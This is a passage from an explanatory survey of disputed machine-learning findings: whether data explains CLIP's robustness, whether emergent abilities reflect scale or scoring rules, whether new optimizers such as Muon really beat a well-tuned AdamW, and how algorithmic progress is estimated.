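3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on what remained.

This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%. The deleted images therefore accounted for only about 5 of the roughly 36 points of effective robustness.

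But the procedure deleted only close matches, so if a test image was a sketch of a dog, many sketches of other animals stayed in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole visual style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used these to build automatic classifiers. They found that at least 6.4% of the 2023 training set were renditions, even after close matches to all the test sets had been removed. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all photographs, and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions.

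| Training set (57 million images) | Average on photograph tests | Average on rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by nearly half, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. The photographs-only set also lacks the ambiguous images, such as collages, that a random sample contains, which could have contributed to the drop. But replacing 13 million photographs with renditions (bottom row) closed almost the whole gap, so the lack of ambiguous images is not needed to explain it.

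The 2024 paper explicitly challenges the 2023 paper's conclusion, and the two share several authors. On the harder photograph tests, including ObjectNet, the photographs-only model had as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Training on varied photographs is therefore enough for robustness to unusual photographs, but CLIP's skill with sketches depends heavily on having trained on drawn or painted images. Radford and colleagues had reported a similar weakness in 2021. CLIP scored only 88% on a standard test of handwritten digits, worse than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels, and they found almost no similar images in its training data.

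Even so, CLIP can transfer some of what it learns from one style to another. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches. A model trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of the sketches correctly. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. When the training set also included sketches of the tested classes, the score was 44.3%. The other styles alone therefore produced a little under half of the total gain.

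Sketches of unrelated objects helped too, raising the score to 36.9%. This may explain why CLIP did so well in 2023 after losing its closest matches, since many other sketches remained. But adding sketches of only some of the classes in the test gave 28.1%, slightly worse than adding no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspect the model learned to classify any sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched.

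### Does language still matter?

The same experiments qualify the finding that language hardly matters. Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on similar mixtures. These classifiers became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP was consistently better. They suggest that richer captions are the reason, though they did not isolate the captions' effect. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) had already revisited the question and concluded that captions improve robustness.

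*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports Fang and colleagues less strongly than it seems to. It compares CLIP with DINO, a method that learns from images alone, after training both on the same 10 million images with the same architecture and settings. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. However, these scores come from fitting a classifier to each model's encodings, the step that had removed most of CLIP's robustness in 2021. In the same test, OpenAI's original CLIP and the original DINO both lose 10.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, despite their very different training data. Since the test doesn't reveal an effect of the data, it is unlikely to reveal an effect of language either.

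The study is more informative about other abilities, where language can matter a lot even if it adds little robustness. CLIP identified car models 74.7% of the time, compared with 54.1% for DINO. With each image encoder connected to a language model, the CLIP version scored 7.5 points higher on questions about text in pictures.

*CLIMP* (2026) revives architecture as a possible explanation. It replaces CLIP's usual transformer networks with a different design called Mamba. On one test, ImageNet-O, the Mamba model beats a standard CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger, and the paper concludes that architecture can outweigh data scale. But the two models' training data also differ in kind, and the comparison uses raw accuracy rather than effective robustness. Averaged over five shifted tests, Mamba led the best transformer by 2 points, far too little to explain CLIP's original jump.

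### Why retraining could answer the question

Once Radford and colleagues had set architecture and model size aside, only five serious candidate explanations remained. Researchers already agreed on a measure, effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues had defined before CLIP existed. Perhaps what helped most is that CLIP's robustness appears in models small enough for a university to train. Liu and colleagues needed only four GPUs and three days for their controlled training. For language models, it is harder to compare the effects of data and model improvements, partly because the interesting gains often appear only in much more expensive systems.

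The effect was also large, with a gap of more than 30 points on sketches, so modest differences in training settings could not easily reverse the conclusion. Settling a dispute about 2 points would have required much more careful tuning.

The largest photographs-only set tested was a seventh the size of CLIP's training set. OpenAI has kept that data private, so outsiders can't remove the renditions from it and retrain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss on renditions stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images.

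There is less evidence about how the role of language changes with scale. The ImageNet-Captions comparison used under half a million images, and the YFCC comparison used 15 million. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with image-only training on the same 2 billion images, using models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. On questions about pictures, CLIP mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and overtook it on average from 5 billion. A comparison at a single size could therefore have favoured either method, depending on the size. Fan and colleagues did not repeat the sketch and rendition tests at that scale.

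## Sudden jumps on benchmarks: scale or the way of scoring

CLIP's advantage on sketches and odd photographs was large under an agreed measure, so researchers argued only about its cause. With language models, they have also argued about whether some capability jumps happened at all. A benchmark score can jump from one model to the next while the underlying ability improves gradually, in which case there is no sudden gain in ability to explain.

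In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing up to about 10²² FLOP, but were well above chance at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

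GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. But scaling up was enough for Google's PaLM, which later scored above chance when enlarged from 62 to 540 billion parameters, without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had suggested. Wei and colleagues warned, however, that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data might lower it.

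### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. They start from the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss on each token of the answer does the same, the probability of getting a token right rises smoothly too:

p = e^(−loss)

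Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right, a rule known as exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

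A plot of the last column alone is almost flat up to 0.90, then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones.

Small tests make jumps in benchmark scores look more sudden. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% scores zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, so it looks as though it can't do the task at all.

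To check the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped on the longer answers. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, the jumps became gradual curves. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match or a multiple-choice grade. That share points to scoring as the cause only if those measures are much less common among BIG-Bench results in general. Their work on image networks is more persuasive. Nobody had reported sudden jumps in these networks, but they produced some by choosing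 a harsh enough measure.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and errors can't compound over 30 tokens.

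A practical objection is also that the rise from 4% to 74% is a real change in what the model is good for to someone who needs the whole answer. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. The scoring argument changes only the explanation for the rise, which no longer requires something special to have happened inside the model at that size.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed that the way multiple-choice tests are scored can weaken the correlation between scores and training compute. They measured this correlation for each question, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions.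 When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from compute because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 5%, but raises a wrong option from 1% to 6%. The right answer has become more than twice as likely, yet the model now picks the wrong one. Using a smoother measure doesn't solve this. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, tracked compute no better than the right answer's share of the probability did. This qualifies the 2023 argument, whose three authors also worked on the 2024 paper.

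Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss rather than scale. They pretrained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same collection of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. The scores of all three models fell on the same curve. In this experiment, model size affected scores only through its effect on loss, and a smaller model could match a larger one's scores by training on more text.

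Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues still found the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they scored each model by the probability it gave to the right option.

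The Brier score started improving before the threshold, but this was misleading. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better. Before the threshold, the models did no better than that, so their scores could have improved just because they became less confident in wrong answers. Scoring can therefore hide a real threshold behind a smooth curve, as well as create a false one through a harsh measure.

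The evidence for a loss threshold of 2.2 comes from only three training runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, but these stayed close to chance on all four tests. The threshold doesn't carry over to models with different training text or a different tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss still tracks ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. Loss is therefore much less useful for finding out whether better data caused a gain.

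### Training on the test task

A model may also score at chance because it has never practised the kind of question on the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this with 56 base models (pretrained but not yet turned into chatbots) of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining. Such practice is different from leakage, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data, a problem that comes up again with reasoning models.

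They fitted an equation that keeps accuracy at chance up to some amount of compute and then lets it rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θ × N

Here C is pretraining compute, and cₑ is the point where scores rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

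The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both tests. Older models improved far more, and some that had scored at chance made double-digit gains.

Equal scores after fine-tuning don't prove that practice caused the original gap, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create such a gap. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the practice material and compared them with the unmodified versions. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads. Fine-tuning both groups afterwards removed these leads.

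Another experiment changed only the question format. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option it rates most probable as a continuation of the text. In this format, older and newer models scored about the same. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Converting MMLU to the cloze format nearly eliminated the newer models' lead on that test, which suggests that much of what looked like greater knowledge was skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

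Practice also moved the apparent threshold on MMLU. This table covers the older models as they went through more of the practice questions:

| Practice questions | Compute at which scores leave chance level (FLOP) | Variation that a straight line explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23 with no change in the scoring rule, whereas switching to the Brier score left the jump on MMLU in place. An ability that seems to need 10²² FLOP may thus need only a twentieth of that plus some practice with the format. Du and colleagues' threshold on the two exams may partly reflect when their models learned to handle multiple choice, but that can't explain the threshold on GSM8K, where the model writes out its answer.

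The newer models' gains are still real. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as malpractice, and people who use a model without fine-tuning it do benefit from that training. But the result attributes the gains to a small amount of data resembling the test rather than to better pretraining in general. A regression on published models that treats gains at equal compute as algorithmic progress would include this effect. The researchers estimate that, after the adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 in the best scores available for a given amount of compute was about six times smaller.

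### One training run per size

Most scaling plots show a single model at each size, but training involves chance, because a random seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Suppose a model scores 90% if it learns a task and 5% if it doesn't, and that 20% of small models and 80% of large ones learn it. The average score then rises from 22% for small models to 73% for large ones. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of getting a small model that fails and a large one that succeeds, which looks like a jump from 5% to 90%.

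In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real training runs. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that could not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a true threshold at three layers, below which no runs succeeded, but most runs succeeded only at well above that size.

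Training hundreds of full language models would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this by randomly resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models 80 times. They then continued training each version on a mixture of news and MMLU-style questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models formed two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around chance or better on the same data. The loss on MMLU answers also formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split.

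Resetting a layer only approximates a separate training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used full training runs of the Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned the task at different points in training, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

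In these runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Baherwani and colleagues linked the jump to attention patterns, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. They recovered most of the gain by copying the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from just after the jump into the copy saved just before it. So some jumps have an internal cause, at least in small models on simple tasks, and greater size makes them happen earlier and more often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, treats it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect internal changes.

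### Forecasting a score

These complications make benchmark scores hard to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found a simple, smooth relationship between loss and score for only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

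The setup also mattered. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one web dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text. A common-sense test had an irregular curve in one project and a clean one in another, and the two projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

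The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and models, so it isn't a general rate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple curve in compute when developers hold the rest of the training fixed. It also notes that post-training produces large differences between models with similar compute. A company forecasting its own next model therefore has an easier task than an outsider comparing models from different developers.

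A newer method helps when small models score near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test gradually easier, for example by showing the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. Without hints, models from a series called Delphi stayed near zero on GSM8K until 10²² FLOP. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%, revealing differences among the smaller models that didn't show up on the plain test. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve relating scores to both compute and the amount of help, then use it to predict scores without help.

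They also tried a stronger form of hint, in which a more capable model that has seen the solution influences each choice of token. They used this method on Delphi models trained on at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of one trained on 10²³ FLOP. The prediction came within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while a standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These figures exclude cases where every model scored zero without hints. The method needs a correct solution or a stronger model, which limits its use for abilities that no model has yet shown.

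A forecaster can first predict something that changes smoothly, such as loss or the probability of a correct token, from a series of models trained on the same data, and then translate that prediction into a task score. Most of the uncertainty should appear in the second step. If the forecast for the 30-token task is a per-token accuracy of 0.97, give or take 0.02, the exact-match score could be anywhere from 21% to 74%. The forecaster can reduce the uncertainty in the second step by giving every model in the series the same practice before testing it, and by running several seeds at the smaller sizes. If one run in five fails to learn the task at those sizes, the forecast should include a chance of outright failure alongside the range.

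## New optimizers: real speed-ups or poorly tuned baselines

These scoring problems mostly don't affect disputes about optimizers, because researchers can compare pretraining loss directly. Published estimates of how much a new optimizer speeds up training still range from almost nothing to a factor of three. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well researchers tuned the older optimizer they used as a baseline.

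During training, software repeatedly calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The optimizer turns these gradients into changes to the parameters. For years, the standard one for language models was AdamW. For each parameter w, it keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of the squared gradient, v. At each step it makes this update:

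new w = w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v lets a parameter with tiny gradients move about as fast as one with large gradients, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Developers choose η, λ and several other settings, called hyperparameters. They usually raise the learning rate at the start of training and lower it towards the end.

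A claim that an optimizer is "twice as fast" usually means that it reaches the same loss with half as many tokens. For a network of fixed size, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. This doesn't necessarily halve the training time, because each step may take longer.

These figures are very sensitive to small errors. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that a 2% difference in loss can translate into a 40% difference in estimated compute, because loss falls so slowly with compute. A slightly mistuned baseline can therefore make a new optimizer look much faster than it is.

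### Ten rivals against a tuned AdamW

The papers that introduced Sophia, MARS and several other optimizers reported speed-ups of about 2x over AdamW, and the SOAP paper reported 1.4x. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the "Chinchilla" amount of data. That amount is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed compute budget.

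They tuned each optimizer separately:

1. In six small settings, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with model size or data, and tuned only those in six larger settings.
3. They fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict good settings for 1.2-billion-parameter models, where a full search for every optimizer would have cost too much.

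To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses at each model size and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's loss. If the other optimizer used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and SOAP, which adjust whole grids of parameters together. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, there was also no visible difference in benchmark scores, with AdamW averaging 67.2% on ten tests and Muon 67.0%.

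At a fixed model size, however, the matrix-based optimizers gained more as the amount of data increased, so the gain did not simply shrink with compute. Wen and colleagues also used fitted curves to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but this extrapolates to a model almost six times larger than any they trained.

### Shared settings and unfinished runs

Many of the earlier comparisons used GPT-3's training recipe, including its learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore be twice as fast as the usual baseline without being any better than a tuned AdamW.

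Using identical settings can make a comparison of optimizers unfair, just as it can for architectures. Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one. Small tuning errors can also change the result. In one test, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its advantage over MARS.

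Another mistake is to compare optimizers partway through training. While the learning rate is high, the parameters keep overshooting good values, which adds to the loss. Much of this extra loss disappears when the learning rate falls, and some optimizers benefit more than others. Here is an invented example with two optimizers, each training on 10 billion tokens:

| Tokens seen | Learning rate | Loss with A | Loss with B |
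|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | At its peak | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| 6 billion | At its peak | 3.30 | 3.24 |
| 10 billion | Near zero | 3.00 | 3.04 |

A produces the better finished model, but a researcher who looked only at the first two rows would call B 1.5 times as fast, because B reaches a loss of 3.30 after 4 billion tokens and A after 6 billion. The first row also doesn't show which optimizer would be better for a run of 4 billion tokens, because a run planned for that length would already have lowered its learning rate. Comparing the optimizers at any training length requires runs planned for that length.

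Wen and colleagues saw real loss curves cross in this way, sometimes more than once. They also describe a subtler problem with the original tests of Sophia. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models under 500 million parameters.

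### Muon in large training runs

Muon has the strongest case against this scepticism. Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. AdamW adjusts each number separately, while Muon treats the averaged gradient for a whole matrix as one object, M, which mathematicians can factor as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V describe independent directions in which the update would change the matrix, and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, leaving U Vᵀ, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the update. Exact factoring is slow, so Muon approximates U Vᵀ with typically five rounds of matrix multiplications. Developers usually keep AdamW for some other parameters, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

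Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI added weight decay to Muon and adjusted the size of its updates. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, they reported about twice the compute efficiency of AdamW, with no need to tune hyperparameters. Wen and colleagues cite this work as an example of both shared settings and comparisons made before training ends.

Moonshot nevertheless went on to use a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, and others followed. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, lists three large open models trained mainly with Muon:

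| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32 trillion |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek chose Muon for faster progress and more stable training. These runs show that Muon works at very large scale, and companies would be unlikely to risk such expensive runs on an optimizer they thought was worse. But the speed-up can't be estimated from these runs because there are no matching AdamW runs to compare them with.

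### How the settings should change with size

Qiu and colleagues responded to the finding that the gains shrink. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a 190-million-parameter model, then used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times over AdamW at every size. The advantage quickly vanished when they left the settings unchanged as the models grew. Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times when they scaled its settings by a rule that suits AdamW.

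Weight decay may explain much of the disagreement. In the AdamW formula, it pulls weights towards zero with strength η × λ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. AdamW's best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so the pull weakens even if λ stays the same. Under Qiu and colleagues' rules, Muon's learning rate for most matrices doesn't fall with width, so λ has to fall instead. Wen and colleagues adjusted only Muon's learning rate for larger models, because changing the other settings seemed unnecessary at small sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters, they ran a full search only for AdamW, to check their predicted settings. Their large Muon models may therefore have been less well tuned than the AdamW baseline, whereas the usual problem is a poorly tuned baseline.

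A sequel from some of the same researchers fits this explanation. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW with Hyperball and about 10% faster with ordinary weight decay. The gain grew with longer training.

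Comparing Muon plus Hyperball with ordinary AdamW changes two things at once, so some of that gain may come from Hyperball, which can also improve AdamW. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, AdamW with Hyperball reached a slightly lower loss in 4,875 steps than ordinary AdamW did in 5,625.

Apte reports another large gain from changing weight decay. Reducing it along with the learning rate let Muon reach the same loss in about 30% fewer steps on a 932-million-parameter model. Both versions used the same hyperparameters, but the version with decreasing weight decay applies less of it overall. A lower constant weight decay might have closed some of the gap, so this comparison may repeat the mistake of using the same settings for both methods.

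| Study | Largest model in the comparison | How the researchers set Muon's hyperparameters at that size | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Moonshot) | 1.5 billion | Matched the size of AdamW's updates | About 2 |
| Wen and colleagues (2025) | 1.2 billion | Extrapolated from smaller tuned models | About 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Scaled learning rate and weight decay by rule | About 1.4 |
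| Wen and colleagues (2026) | 1.2 billion | Held the size of the weights constant | 1.2 to 1.3 |

As of 2026, the better-tuned comparisons consistently show that Muon needs fewer tokens than AdamW at around a billion parameters, but the gain is well below twofold. It is uncertain whether the gain lasts at the scale of Kimi K2, because a full search for good settings would take far too much compute at that size. Researchers have to rely on a scaling rule to choose the settings, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

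### Large batches and slower steps

The largest published comparison is NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. It focused on batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Large batches let developers spread the work over more chips. Muon remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse.

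With equal batches of 25 million tokens, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon averaged 82.5% on maths tests, compared with 79.7% for AdamW, and the two had equal scores on coding. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used double the batch size and scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.3 points lower on maths. The researchers introduced large batches gradually for Muon but not for the AdamW baseline, so the 72-billion comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer. They also transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the size of the updates, a method that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon. The study is good evidence that Muon's advantage can persist at this scale, particularly with large batches, but it doesn't establish how big that advantage is.

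An optimizer that needs fewer tokens can also lose its advantage when researchers compare training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters on a single chip. Muon did better than AdamW when both had the same amount of data, but worse when both had the same training time, because the optimizer step took up more than half of Muon's training time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon's advantage per step persisted from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but its slower steps cancelled some or all of the benefit.

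Good software can remove most of this overhead. When NVIDIA measured the training speed of Kimi K2 on 256 chips, the model's own calculations ran only about 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW. *Dion3* (2026) argues that Moonshot also benefited from an architecture that kept most matrices small, and from the software of the time, which happened to store data in a way that suited Muon. A developer with a different architecture may save just as many tokens but less time.

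### The same problem with architectures

Poorly matched baselines had already been a problem in comparisons of architectures. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, with modern training methods. With the same architecture and no extra data, it reached 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, several points above its score with older methods. Anyone who compared a new architecture trained with modern methods to the old ResNet-50 score would have credited the new architecture with gains that came from better training.

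*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) retested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, using the same software and training recipe. Most gave no improvement. Narang and colleagues suspected that many changes help only in the setting where their inventors tested them, or depend on details of the original software.

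*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer changes and larger models. Only two passed a strict statistical test at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, training with one of those two failed in all three runs.

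## From LSTMs to Transformers: efficiency gains that depend on scale

Most changes to the transformer produce little or no gain when researchers retest them, yet estimates of how fast language-model training has improved overall are very high. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a regression to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

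Their equation starts from a standard formula in which loss falls as the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, increase. It then treats each newer model as if it had more parameters and data than it really did:

loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which developers get better at using parameters and data. The fit estimates these rates along with the constants A, B, α and β. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at the combined rate g + h.

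In the preferred version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best-fitting versions widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction in required compute of between 256-fold and 1.6-fold.

Extrapolating the estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive because their data don't show even a 10,000-fold gain. They also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, and using Shapley values, they attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling.

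### What could bias the regression

Like other simple regressions on published models, the equation treats all developers' methods as equally good in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this makes progress over time look too slow if developers with better methods also use more data, and too fast if better methods let them use less. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

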